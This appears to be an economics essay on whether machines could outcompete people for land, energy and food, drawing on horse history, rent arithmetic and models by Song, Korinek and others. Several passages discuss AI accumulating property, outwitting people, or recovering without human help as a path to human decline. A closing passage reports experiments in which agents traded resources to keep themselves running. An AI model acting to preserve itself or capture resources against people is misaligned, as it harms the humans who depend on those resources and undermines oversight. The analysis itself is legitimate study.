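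Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the example of a horse that can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles in a day, and a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor is free to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if that extra hauling earns less than the horse's daily keep costs, the farmer does better without the horse.

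For a long time, new machines created work for horses. A horse could pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road. Railways ruined the long-distance coaches. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches a day ran in early 1830 and only one by 1833. But horses were also needed to carry the trains' goods and passengers to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The US horse population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026).

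Engines then arrived that could do almost everything a horse did. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports that American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. About two thirds of the farms that still worked them in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days a year. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but this only slowed the decline. Horses also needed stables and people to look after them, and Smith thinks that city land and human time mattered more than feed. The whole country had 6.65 million horses in 2023, according to the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study*. Much of the work left for them, such as racing and pony rides, requires a horse.

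*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates that feeding horses and mules took about 93 million acres of American cropland at its peak in 1915. As the animals disappeared, farmers could put that land to more profitable use. This part of the comparison should worry people most, because people need cropland too.

In other respects the comparison is weak. People with a wage or a pension gain when food gets cheaper, whereas horses owned nothing, so their owners kept the savings when hay became cheaper. Horses also could not buy and operate tractors, sell their services to one another or vote for a government that would feed them. Their owners decided how many foals to breed. In 1940, federally inspected slaughterhouses took only 6 per cent of the animals that disappeared from farms, which suggests that much of the decline at that time came from farmers not replacing animals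 that died. The history of horses shows that useful work may not pay for a worker's upkeep, but how people would fare depends heavily on what they own and whether they keep political power.

### Could people simply work for one another?

If the owners of machines no longer need human workers, the workers could still bake, build, teach and nurse for one another, as they do now. Restrepo's imaginary zone without AGI is a formal version of this argument, which works under one condition.

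Imagine a village of 100 people, each needing 4 loaves a day. A villager who farms a plot produces 6, so 67 farmers can feed everyone and the other 33 can mend clothes, teach and look after the sick. If the villagers own their plots and have their own firewood or solar panels, they can carry on like this even if a machine elsewhere could do all of this work better.

If they rent the plots, and the landlord can let the land to a company that farms with machines, the rent rises to whatever the company would pay.

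| Daily rent per plot | Left from each farmer's 6 loaves | Farmers needed to feed 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 loaves | 67 |
| 1 loaf | 5 loaves | 80 |
| 2 loaves | 4 loaves | 100 |
| 3 loaves | 3 loaves | The village cannot feed itself |

At a rent of 2 loaves, everyone has to farm and nobody is left to teach or nurse. At 3, the village goes hungry, although its people work as hard and as well as before. If the villagers own the land, the same rise in rents makes them richer. At 10 loaves a plot, they could rent the 67 plots to the company and receive 6.7 loaves each without working. High rents would hurt them only if they lost the land, perhaps through debt or a property tax they could not pay.

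Villagers cannot solve this problem by working for one another. If a barber and a nurse each pay the other $100, each has as much money as before, and neither is any closer to paying a landlord or an electricity company outside the village. In the long run, the village as a whole can pay outsiders only with wages, capital income or transfers that come from outside. Byrnes likewise argues that if people's only income came from jobs that depend on appealing to human customers, their collective wealth would dwindle to nothing as they bought goods and services from AI.

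### Would rich people pay for human company?

People might keep selling to the owners of machines if those owners wanted some things done by a person. Imas (2026), in *What will be scarce?*, expects such work to become a large part of rich economies. He calls it the relational sector, where the person doing the work is part of what the customer pays for. His examples include nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, personal chefs and live performers. He says education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services together already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

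Imas's main argument is that people want different things as they get richer. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, because people can eat only so much and spend the rest of their income on other things. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas cites research attributing more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices.

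He also has experimental evidence that people want what others can't have. In one study, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that some others, chosen at random, couldn't get it. In another, a print by a human artist was valued 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, but the increase was only 21 per cent if AI had been involved.

These experiments are better evidence about art than about nursing. A buyer may want a unique print because a person made it, but a patient mostly wants to get better. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He accepts that some work, such as sport, may be valuable only because people do it. But he thinks even if everyone considered some form of art infinitely valuable, it would support growing wages for only a few people.

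Trammell doubts that the demand would last. In a reply to Imas, he points out that the rich have probably spent a larger share of their money on human performers than the poor since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost none of their income on performers, because inventors have given them so many other things to buy. He develops the argument in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by Forethought. Albrecht reports a comparison it makes with the original Coca-Cola, which once had half the American soft drink market but fell below a fifth as new drinks appeared. AI could likewise keep inventing things that compete with human services for customers' money and time.

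Albrecht replies that human work can survive without outcompeting AI everywhere. If AI captured 85 per cent of spending, and at least 30 per cent of the rest went to the people doing the work, labour would still receive at least 4.5 per cent of all income. Both percentages are assumptions, but they can be used to calculate what a small labour share would pay.

Today many of the customers for care, teaching and restaurant meals are wage earners, who pay directly or through taxes and insurance. If wages collapse elsewhere, these services would depend mainly on customers with income from property. Suppose one person in ten has such an income and the other nine each need $9,000 a year to survive. Each owner would then have to spend $81,000 a year on the work of those nine people.

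This might be affordable in a very rich economy. If nearly everyone depends on wages and labour receives 4.5 per cent of income, average pay reaches $9,000 when output per person reaches $200,000, roughly twice the current American level. Many people would still fall short if a few stars earned most of the money. Imas limits his forecast to rich countries and is more worried about poorer ones, whose economies rely on making goods that machines could make instead. He also notes that land and energy may absorb much of people's income. If rent and food doubled, as in the earlier example, subsistence would cost $16,000, and output per person would have to reach about $356,000 for average pay to cover it. If the cost of subsistence rose as fast as output, no amount of growth would be enough.

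## When would AI make land, energy and food more expensive?

The rent on a field goes up when somebody bids more for it, and cheap robots and software do not cause that on their own. The bidder needs extra money, which might come from what people save as other goods get cheaper. Song models where those savings go.

### Where the savings go

Song imagines an economy with an automated good, which could be anything from AI tutoring to robot-built furniture, a fixed good, such as land, and a numeraire, the good in which everyone counts prices. The numeraire doubles as a general-purpose resource. People can use it directly or hand it to firms, which turn each unit into $A$ units of the automated good. Better automation raises $A$ and lowers the price of the automated good, $q = 1/A$. The total rent on land is then

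$$p\bar{S} = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}(M - qX)$$

Here $p$ is the rent on a unit of land, $\bar{S}$ the amount of land, $M$ everyone's total resources, and $qX$ total spending on the automated good. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how strongly people want land and the numeraire. Rents are a fixed proportion of the resources left after people pay for the automated good, so with $M$ fixed, rents rise only if total spending on that good falls.

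Suppose $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, and a town has resources of 100 and spends 40 of them on automated goods. Rents come to 60. Then the price of automated goods halves. If the townspeople buy the same amount as before, they spend 20 and rents rise to 80. If they buy twice as much, they still spend 40 and rents stay at 60. If they buy three times as much, they spend 60 and rents fall to 40.

Rents in this town also could not rise above 100, an increase of two thirds, even if spending on automated goods fell to nothing. That increase would hurt tenants, but it is far smaller than the 500-fold rise that Barnett's formula produced earlier, because Barnett's economy grows while Song keeps $M$ the same. If AI also multiplied the resources people have to spend, rents would rise along with them.

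How much more of the automated good people buy depends on how quickly they get enough of it. Song measures this by the curvature of the value people get from the good, $\rho = -xv''/v'$, which is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit falls when someone has 1 per cent more of the good. If curvature is above one, people spend less on the good and rents rise. If it is below one, they buy so much more that rents fall. If it is exactly one, rents do not change.

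Song checks this by simulating identical people, each with 10 units of the numeraire and one unit of land, as automation becomes 100,000 times as productive. Song reports how the price of land changes, and the other figures follow from the same equations.

| Curvature | Spending on the automated good, per person | Price of land | Change in the price of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.23 → 9.95 | 3.77 → 0.05 | −3.716 |
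| 1 | 6.67 → 6.67 | 3.33 → 3.33 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 7.22 → 0.09 | 2.78 → 9.91 | +7.131 |

The same technology makes land almost free in the first row and about three and a half times as expensive in the last. The simulation tests Song's algebra and uses no data, so it can't show which row is realistic. Imas cites the historical fall in the share of income spent on food, which suggests a curvature above one for any single product. But Trammell's point about Coca-Cola suggests that this may not hold for automated goods as a group. If AI keeps inventing new things to buy, people may never have enough of these goods, and they will have less left to bid for land. New products could therefore hold down rents, though they might also ruin the market for human company.

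A resource can lose value even when its supply is fixed. In another of Song's simulations, demand for the automated good stays constant while better technology gets more out of a fixed stock of computing hardware, and the total rent on the hardware falls from 64 to almost nothing. When the hardware instead puts a firm cap on output and people want more than the cap allows, the rent rises from 446 to 607. Cropland could gain or lose value for the same reason. People can eat only so much, so if each hectare grows more food, farmland may become cheap even though nobody can make more of it.

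Song's model includes only people as buyers and does not focus on employment. Someone who has lost their wages could still be unable to pay rent even if it had halved. Song also notes that the prediction about prices fails if higher rents lead people to supply more of the fixed good, so the prediction depends heavily on which necessities really are fixed.

### How quickly can supply grow?

Electricity supply is the easiest to expand. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world used 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and expects consumption to grow by 3.6 per cent in 2026 (*Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*, 2026). New solar panels alone should add around 600 TWh that year, enough to meet more than half of the growth.

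The new supply is also cheap. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) puts the average cost of power at $44 per megawatt-hour (MWh) from new solar farms and $33 from new onshore wind farms. *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that power from solar farms with enough batteries to run round the clock costs $54 to $82 per MWh in sunny regions. Power from new gas plants costs more than $100 per MWh. If developers can keep building at these costs, extra demand should not keep electricity prices far above them for long.

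New electricity supply can take years to build. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, writes that a turbine ordered today would not start running until 2031 on average. Turbine prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. He blames a shortage of castings, factory space and skilled workers. Large transformers take up to four years to arrive, twice as long as in 2021, according to the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*, and permits delay power lines even more. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) reports that queues for grid connections have reached record lengths. These shortages should pass, because people (or robots) can make more of what is scarce, but five years of unaffordable electricity is long enough to ruin a household.

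Farmland is much harder to expand. The world has 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, only 5 per cent more than in 2001, according to *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025) by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Most of the gain came from Africa, while North America lost 25 million hectares. Pastures shrank by 150 million hectares over the same period. The FAO's *Better land, soil and water management key to feeding 10 billion people* (2025) says that expanding farmland is no longer viable, because clearing more forest would damage the ecosystems that farming depends on.

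Farmers have grown more food mainly by getting more out of each hectare. According to the same FAO report, agricultural output tripled in 60 years on just 8 per cent more land. Output per hectare therefore rose about 2.8-fold, or 1.7 per cent a year. That is fast enough to feed a growing population, but it would not keep up if demand for land doubled every few years.

Housing needs far less space than food. IndiFoodBev's *Food resources are not infinite, warns FAO report* gives FAO figures showing that urban areas grew from 33 million hectares in 1992 to 71 million in 2015, which was still less than a twentieth of the area of the world's cropland. More than 60 per cent of that growth replaced fertile cropland, which shows that builders can easily outbid farmers. But housing is expensive mainly in particular places, near jobs, hospitals and relatives, where builders can add floors but nobody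 can add land. People without jobs would not have to live near one, so cheap housing in remote places might become more useful.

Water is more a local problem than a global one. The FAO expects agriculture to need 25 per cent more fresh water by 2050. Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable* reports that farmers have already more than doubled the area they irrigate since 1964. Many of the easy sources are therefore probably in use. Coastal cities can use electricity to desalinate seawater, and households need fairly little water for drinking and washing. Crops need vastly more water per person, often far from the coast, so cheap electricity would do more to secure drinking water than to irrigate fields.

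Metals are different because using them does not destroy them. A recycler can melt down an old copper cable and make a new one, and mining companies can turn to poorer ores if they use more energy and money. The IEA finds that, after inflation, cables have nearly doubled in price since 2019 and power transformers cost about 75 per cent more, though overstretched factories are part of the reason. People need very little metal to stay alive, so expensive copper would hurt the poor mostly by making electricity and housing more expensive.

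Cropland and well-placed housing land are therefore the closest of the five to being fixed in supply. Both are also linked to electricity, because solar panels take up land.

### Wheat or solar panels?

The world has 0.19 hectares (about 0.47 acres) of cropland per person, not counting pasture. Some of it grows animal feed, fuel and cotton, so a person living on grain and beans would need less.

In Illinois, solar and wind developers offer landowners far more than cropland rents for. Farm Policy News' *US Cropland Tops $6,000 per Acre for First Time in 2026* (2026) puts the average cropland rent in 2026 at $261 an acre in Illinois and $160 nationally. In a survey of Illinois farm managers covering the first half of 2026, 62.5 per cent reported offers of $1,000 to $1,999 an acre for new solar or wind leases, and none reported less than $1,000, according to AgriNews' *Farm managers surveyed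 on renewable energy agreements* (2026). The survey does not separate solar from wind, but Dairy Herd Management's *Farmers Are Now Being Offered $1,000 Per Acre or More* covers solar offers from across the country and reports that 58 per cent were above $1,000 an acre.

| Use of the land | Rent per acre, per year | Rent on one person's cropland, per year | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops in Illinois | $261 | $123 | $0.34 |
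| Energy lease, low offer | $1,000 | $470 | $1.29 |
| Energy lease, high offer | $1,999 | $939 | $2.57 |

Rent is only part of the cost of food. The FAO values the world's agricultural output at almost $900 per hectare. Across 4.8 billion hectares of agricultural land, that comes to about $530 a year for each person, or $1.45 a day, before milling, transport and retail. If rents on all cropland rose to match the energy leases and farmers passed the whole increase on to customers, the $1.45 would become roughly $2.40 to $3.70 a day.

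The World Bank's *Measuring Poverty* puts the line for extreme poverty at $3.00 a day, and about one person in ten lives below it. Food alone would cost someone at the line between 80 and 123 per cent of their daily budget. The comparison is rough, partly because the line uses 2021 prices and would be somewhat higher in today's dollars. The line also adjusts for the low cost of living in poor countries, so people there have fewer actual dollars to spend on food at world prices. Illinois has some of the best farmland anywhere, and developers would presumably pay less for a dry field far from a power line.

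A bigger problem with this scenario is that it has not happened even in Illinois. Nearly half of the farm managers surveyed had a farm sign a new wind or solar agreement in those six months, yet ordinary cropland in the state still rents for $261, and the national average rent fell by a dollar in 2026. Developers pay $1,000 for a field because it is near a power line with spare capacity, and they have no use for most other fields. All farmland would earn what the leases pay only if developers kept wanting more land regardless of its location.

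They are nowhere near that point. pv magazine (2025) describes a study of 719 solar farms in the western United States, which averaged 24.7 watts of capacity per square metre of site, including roads and fences. If panels produce a fifth of their capacity on average, a hectare yields about 430 MWh a year. Generating the 600 TWh that solar adds each year would then take about 1.4 million hectares, even with no panels on roofs. The world's cropland has been growing by more than twice that area each year. In the same study, 38 per cent of the sites had once been cropland.

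Global estimates also suggest there is plenty of room for solar power. An affluent world of 8 billion people that ran entirely on solar would need panels on an area equal to 1 per cent of agricultural land, according to pv magazine's *Assessing the area intensity of PV* (2023). In McGill University's *Making solar power's land use more efficient*, the engineer Sarah Marie Jordaan, whose group mapped nearly 69,000 solar installations in 65 countries, reports that rapid solar growth on the way to net-zero emissions would take a "negligible amount of land globally". But both estimates cover energy for people, and an economy of machines might use a hundred times as much.

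### How high could the rent go?

Today's leases show what solar developers must pay to persuade a landowner when there are plenty of other fields to choose from, not the most they could pay. If sites became scarce, developers would bid up the rent until farmland was no cheaper for them than the next best place to get power. Since an acre yields 175 MWh a year, each dollar per MWh that a developer saves by using farmland is worth up to $175 an acre in annual rent.

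*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* and pv magazine's figure for gas imply a cost gap of at least $56 per MWh between new solar farms and new gas plants. *Global land and solar energy relationships for sustainability*, a study by Jordaan's group, estimates that rooftop panels cost an extra $34 per MWh in the United States and $51 in India. The $5 used below for desert sites is only an illustration of what a longer power line might add.

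| Next best source of power | Extra cost per MWh | Highest rent worth paying, per acre | Rent on one person's cropland, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels in a desert | $5 | $875 | $1.13 |
| Panels on American roofs | $34 | $6,000 | $7.70 |
| New gas plants | $56 | $9,800 | $12.60 |

If roofs were the only alternative to farmland for solar panels, rent alone could come to more than twice the poverty line, so roofs would do little to protect the poor. Deserts would protect them much better, because a developer who could connect to a desert cheaply enough would have no reason to pay even today's lease rates for a wheat field.

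Better solar panels may not keep land rents down. Berkeley Lab's *Utility-scale PV's power (MW/acre) and energy (MWh/acre) density have improved significantly* (2022) found that the energy American solar farms get from an acre rose by 25 to 33 per cent between 2011 and 2019. This reduces the land needed for a given amount of power, but it also makes each acre more valuable to a developer. If demand for power has no obvious limit, rents could still rise.

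### Getting food from less land

Higher yields would reduce the added cost of food. If output per hectare rose another 2.8-fold, as it has over the past 60 years, and diets stayed the same, each person would need about a third as much cropland. Matching the energy leases would then add $0.34 to $0.80 a day to the cost of food, instead of $0.95 to $2.24. Yields could still rise a lot in some places. The FAO says that rainfed crops in sub-Saharan Africa yield only 24 per cent of what they could with good management, so farmers there could in principle grow four times as much on the same fields. They would need fertiliser and often more water, both of which take energy. Part of any gain would also go to meeting higher demand, because the FAO expects the world to need 50 per cent more food, feed and fibre in 2050 than in 2012.

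Growing food indoors to save cropland can make the problem worse. A person eats about 1 MWh of food energy a year. Plants store only a small fraction of the light that falls on them, and lamps waste some of the electricity they use. If an indoor farm turned 1 per cent of its electricity into edible energy, it would need 100 MWh per person a year. At $54 per MWh, the price of the cheapest round-the-clock solar power, that would cost about $15 per person a day. The solar panels would cover around 2,300 square metres per person, more than the 1,900 square metres of cropland the farm would replace.

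Microbes that feed on hydrogen or other chemicals made with electricity could be far more efficient. If a factory could turn 10 per cent of its electricity into food, feeding one person would take only about 230 square metres of solar panels and about $1.50 of electricity a day. That would free most of the world's cropland, but it would also tie the price of food to the price of electricity, so anyone outbid for electricity would lose their food too. At $108 per MWh, the electricity for a day's food would cost almost as much as the World Bank's poverty line of $3.00 a day.

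### Getting power from other land

Solar developers can also avoid fertile land or share it with farming. Panels over pasture cost nearly the same as ordinary solar farms, according to pv magazine, and animals can graze between the rows. The world has twice as much pasture as cropland. Panels can float on lakes and calm seas too, though few do so far.

Deserts offer the most room for solar panels. The FAO counts 4,150 million hectares of land that is neither farm nor forest, including deserts, glaciers and cities. Panels on a tenth of that area would produce about six times as much electricity as the world now uses. How long this would protect farmland depends almost entirely on how fast demand for electricity grows. If it kept growing at the 3.6 per cent a year that the IEA expects for 2026, the world would take about 50 years to use that much, which leaves plenty of time for crop yields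 to rise. If machines doubled the world's electricity use every three years, it would take about eight years.

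## What happens if machines compete with people as buyers?

People are unlikely to double their own use of electricity every three years. Demand could grow that fast only if machines used the power to serve their owners, serve other machines or build more of themselves. Song's model leaves out machines as buyers. Korinek's *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) includes them by describing people and machines in the same terms.

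Economists normally call what a person buys consumption and what a firm spends on a machine investment. Korinek calls both absorption, meaning the resources that go into maintaining, improving or multiplying something. As he told the Darden School of Business, where he teaches, people consume food and machines absorb electricity, "but the basic economic function is the same". Both also supply work, and both grow in number according to what they absorb:

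$$L_i' = G_i(x_i)\,L_i$$

$L_i$ is the number of people or machines now, $L_i'$ the number in the next period, $x_i$ what each one absorbs, and $G_i$ the growth that results. Numbers stay the same when each one absorbs exactly its upkeep, $s_i$, grow when it absorbs more, and shrink when it absorbs less. This holds even if machines don't want anything, because investors will pay for another server farm if the first earns more than it costs to run.

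### A wage set by a machine's upkeep

In Korinek's main example, people and machines do the same work on a fixed amount of land or energy, $T$:

$$Y = T^{\alpha}(A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^{1-\alpha}$$

$A_h$ and $A_m$ are the amounts of work that one person and one machine do, and $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to the owners of $T$. If $E$ stands for all the work in the brackets, the marginal products of a person and a machine are

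$$w_h = (1-\alpha)A_h\left(\frac{T}{E}\right)^{\alpha} \qquad w_m = (1-\alpha)A_m\left(\frac{T}{E}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The two differ only in $A_h$ and $A_m$, so a machine that does ten people's work always earns ten times a person's wage. As in the earlier example of the field, machines multiply until the last one only just covers its upkeep, so that $w_m = s_m$. At that point the human wage is

$$w_h = \frac{A_h}{A_m}\,s_m$$

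If the machine costs $2 a day to run and replace, a person earns 20 cents a day.

In this result, the human wage depends on neither the amount of land nor what a person needs to live on. More land would bring more machines but no better pay. If the machine's $2 all goes on electricity and the price of electricity doubles, the human wage doubles to 40 cents but buys the same amount of electricity as before.

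The land share $\alpha$ doesn't affect the final wage, but it strongly affects how many machines it takes to get there. For pay to fall from $20 a day to 20 cents, total work has to grow by a factor of $100^{1/\alpha}$. That is 10,000-fold if land earns half of all income, and $10^{20}$-fold if it earns a tenth, which would take far more machines than the Earth could hold. Like Barnett's formula, this one keeps land's share fixed. In the more general formula used earlier, with land hard to replace (an elasticity of ½) and initially earning a tenth of income, a 91-fold expansion would cut wages just as much. Wages therefore end up at 20 cents if machines keep multiplying, but the model can't be used to predict when.

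### Who owns the land?

Suppose 100 people share a valley and each needs $25 a day to live, about what the woman in the earlier example needs. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume land earns half of all income. Before the machines arrive, each person gets $12.50 a day in wages and $12.50 in rent. Then machines like the one above multiply until another would not pay for itself. Each person's wage falls to 20 cents a day, but if people still own all the land, total rent rises from $1,250 a day to $78,125.

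| Share of the land that people own | Income per person, per day |
|---|---|
| All of it | $781 |
| Half | $586 |
| A tenth | $149 |
| A hundredth | $16 |
| None | $0.10 |

The table assumes that people share their land equally and that machines spend the rent from the remaining land on more machines. With this rent, machines keep multiplying after their work alone no longer covers their upkeep, so wages in the last row fall to 10 cents instead of 20.

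Korinek's model is much less bleak than its wage suggests. The valley's people could live on the rent from slightly less than 2 per cent of the land, but only if all of them have a share. A tenant whose neighbours own the whole valley earns 20 cents a day and cannot afford to live there. The example also has only one good, so food cannot become expensive compared with everything else. If food did, the $149 might buy less of it than $25 used to.

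Korinek describes the possible outcomes as a frontier, made up of the largest combinations of people and machines that the land can support permanently. Without machines, the valley supports 100 people at $25 a day. With machines, and with people owning all the land, it could support about 3,150 people at $25 a day, alongside nearly 39,000 machines. The other end of the frontier has 156,250 machines and no people. Land ownership determines where on the frontier the economy ends up. Korinek says the machines at the end that is best for people can be seen as people's property or as "emancipated but broke", because they earn only their upkeep.

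A machine helps people only if it adds more to output than it costs. The first machine in the valley would add $125 a day, so if it cost more than that each day, it would use up resources that could have fed someone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also allows for both outcomes. It treats the resources that AI absorbs as a predator on the economy's surplus, but in one of its cases output grows fast enough to cover AI's costs and a large rise in human consumption.

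### When would people disappear?

Korinek then lets machines become more productive indefinitely. He finds that human wages and human numbers both tend towards zero, with three exceptions.

People survive if they stay at their own end of the frontier, where machines have no property rights. In the valley, this would keep people alive, but their wages would keep falling as machines improved, so everyone would have to live on rent.

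People also survive if machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into human necessities. This is clearly not the case today, since machines use land and energy, but it would be closer to true if they ran on solar power in remote deserts.

The remaining exception is the case where machines need something only human labour can provide. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study a similar case. AI systems that share the same software can all fail at once, and people then decide which ones to restart. If people favour systems that have helped them, helpful systems recover better and become more common. This works only if people can tell which systems are helpful and if AI cannot easily restart itself. As long as AI cannot restart itself at all, it cannot drive human numbers to zero, because a shrinking human population leaves AI more vulnerable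 too. That protection disappears once AI can recover and grow alone. A smaller population can then offer AI less help, so AI gains less by helping people, and their decline may speed up. The model has no land or prices, and it assumes that AI systems working for themselves harm people. It supports the logic of Korinek's exception but gives little indication of how much rent anyone would pay.

If people keep their land, their numbers eventually stop falling. If 100 people own a hundredth of the valley, each gets only $16, but if their number falls to 62 and the survivors inherit the land, each has enough to live on. People would disappear completely only if they also lost their land.

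People could lose land and other resources to machines without anyone breaking the law. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, suggests that machines might accumulate property because they are more productive or more patient than people. They might also take resources by outwitting people or by force, and he cites computer viruses as an existing example of machines gaining resources outside the market. Korinek and Stiglitz add that AI systems could earn higher returns from land and would therefore outbid people for it, which is why they suggest limiting land sales to AI systems.

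Machines could eventually outbid people just by spending less of their wealth each year. Suppose people own 90 per cent of all wealth and machines own the rest. Both earn the same return, but people spend 4 per cent of their wealth each year and machines spend 1 per cent. People's share of wealth falls to 29 per cent after a century and to less than 2 per cent after two. If returns are above about 4 per cent, people get richer in money terms throughout. But in Song's model a person's share of a good in fixed supply depends partly on their share of all purchasing power, so people could still end up with very little land.

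### How the change might unfold

Korinek and Stiglitz describe how this might happen, though they warn that the scenario requires some suspension of disbelief. At first, it looks like an ordinary boom. AI systems mostly buy things that few people need, such as silicon, so they have little effect on the cost of living. Workers without useful skills lose income, but humanity as a whole gains from higher productivity and from trade with the machines. People who own what AI needs, such as programming skills or intellectual property, do especially well.

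As AI systems multiply, they compete harder for land and energy, and prices rise beyond what most people can afford. Korinek and Stiglitz think machines would outcompete people because they improve so much faster. The amount of food and shelter it takes to raise a child has hardly changed, whereas the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. If a machine that does ten people's work costs $2,000 a day, a person earns $200 a day once there are enough of these machines. If the machine's cost then halves every two years, the wage falls to $25 after six years and about 20 cents after twenty. Wages would take longer to fall this far if motors, batteries and buildings get cheaper more slowly than chips, or if machines take longer to multiply.

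Eventually people have to cut back so far that the human population falls. Korinek and Stiglitz do not think this has to involve starvation, because people now choose how many children to have. The population could fall just because more and more couples decided they couldn't afford to give children the space, education and prospects they wanted for them. If couples had one child on average, each generation would be half the size of the last.

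If machines compete with people for housing, everyone could have enough to eat but be unable to afford a second bedroom for children. This effect would be hard to recognise because many rich countries already have too few births to replace their populations, even without machines bidding for homes.

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider a version in which the competitors are people. If the rich could buy much greater intelligence, they could pull so far ahead that they would be, in economic terms, a separate species. Everyone else would face the same competition for land and energy. Neither outcome is inevitable. Korinek and Stiglitz note that AI might overcome each shortage in turn, much as people have so far avoided running out of fossil fuels.

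### Does production need human customers?

Korinek argues that an economy can work perfectly well without human buyers, in the extreme case where machines produce only for other machines. He therefore considers it a fallacy to say, as many do, that companies cannot prosper by impoverishing everyone because they would have nobody left to sell to.

Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a steel company that buys mining robots from a robot company and sells it steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, both can keep expanding without selling anything to a person. The post describes this as unlikely except by accident, because the first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that benefits no one. It also suggests that tracing ownership back far enough should always lead to human shareholders.

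*Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) argues that robots cannot multiply without human approval if people own the iron ore. That is true, but the ore's owner would probably approve at a good enough price. The sale would hurt people who need the land above the ore but do not own it, and it would not require their approval.

A lot of spending already goes to things other than consumption. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, classifies 68 per cent of American spending in the second quarter of 2018 as human absorption and 18 per cent as machine absorption. He thinks the machines' share is too low because companies record most of their AI spending as running costs. But the 18 per cent is investment as defined in the national accounts, which includes new houses. Most of the other investment presumably went into producing things for people eventually, so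 the figure shows only that spending does not have to come directly from consumers.

In a stronger version of the objection, the owners of machines have everything they want and stop spending. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners. Machines take over the fishing and then the coconut picking, and the workers lose all their income. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, which comes to 200 items for all 10 owners. The machines could produce 10,000, but most stand idle.

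He also works through an example with numbers. Output is whatever people are willing to buy:

$$Y = \frac{\kappa_0}{1-m}$$

$\kappa_0$ is spending that does not depend on income, and $m$ is the average share of each extra dollar of income that people spend. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. When workers receive 60 per cent of income, $m$ is 0.62, and with $\kappa_0$ at 38, output is $38/(1 - 0.62) = 100$. AI then cuts the workers' share to 5 per cent, which lowers $m$ to 0.235. Cheaper goods raise $\kappa_0$ only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to $40/(1 - 0.235)$, or about 52.

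In this version, the money that owners save disappears from the economy, whereas normally they would invest it. When Imas includes investment, keeping output at 100 would require investing more than half of that output, which he considers unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects. Without them, output falls to about 37. But Korinek's machines could be those projects, since each one pays for itself as long as it earns more than its upkeep. If owners have all they want, the result could therefore be either a slump or an economy that grows mainly by building machines, depending on whether they can invest their savings profitably.

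These outcomes would affect the poor differently. In a slump, land would stand idle along with the machines, so rents should fall. Imas's unemployed workers might be able to fish by hand if the owners let them use the shore, but in Korinek's economy somebody else would always have a use for it. Imas thinks output is unlikely to fall, because automation will probably be gradual, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would respond.

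A shortage of savings could also slow the spread of machines. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages for old age and those savings pay for capital. As software lasts longer, it competes with the people who write it, so wages and savings fall. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent and then drops to 4.2 per cent below its starting level, while the capital stock shrinks by 65 per cent. A higher saving rate prevents the decline. This limit would not apply to a company that could pay for new machines out of its own profits.

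### Who would the machine buyer be?

Machines already place orders, make payments and trade securities, as Korinek and Stiglitz pointed out in 2017, but the money belongs to people or companies. An AI with property rights could keep what it earned. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) reports that at least four American states explicitly prohibit AI personhood, while Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely. Hoel and Aguirre argue that such a company would in practice give the agent a corporation's rights. A Kentucky state representative plans to introduce a bill confirming that AI cannot be a person (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

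Legislators might let AI systems own property for reasons unrelated to the systems' welfare. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss how courts could deal with harm caused by an AI agent. If victims could sue the agent itself, it would need assets in its own name for a court to seize. A rule meant to protect victims would then create the property-owning machines in Korinek's model. The law could instead require every agent to be registered to a person or company responsible for its actions. Even as separate legal entities, machines might not be independent of their owners. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises an argument that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could split a business among many of them, each with very little capital. The wealth would then still belong to people.

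Some evidence suggests that AI systems would trade to keep themselves running. In experiments reported in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to continue operating produced and exchanged resources without economic instructions. However, the researchers had built scarcity and the need for energy into the environment, so the results are little help in predicting whether an AI without such a need would start buying electricity for itself.

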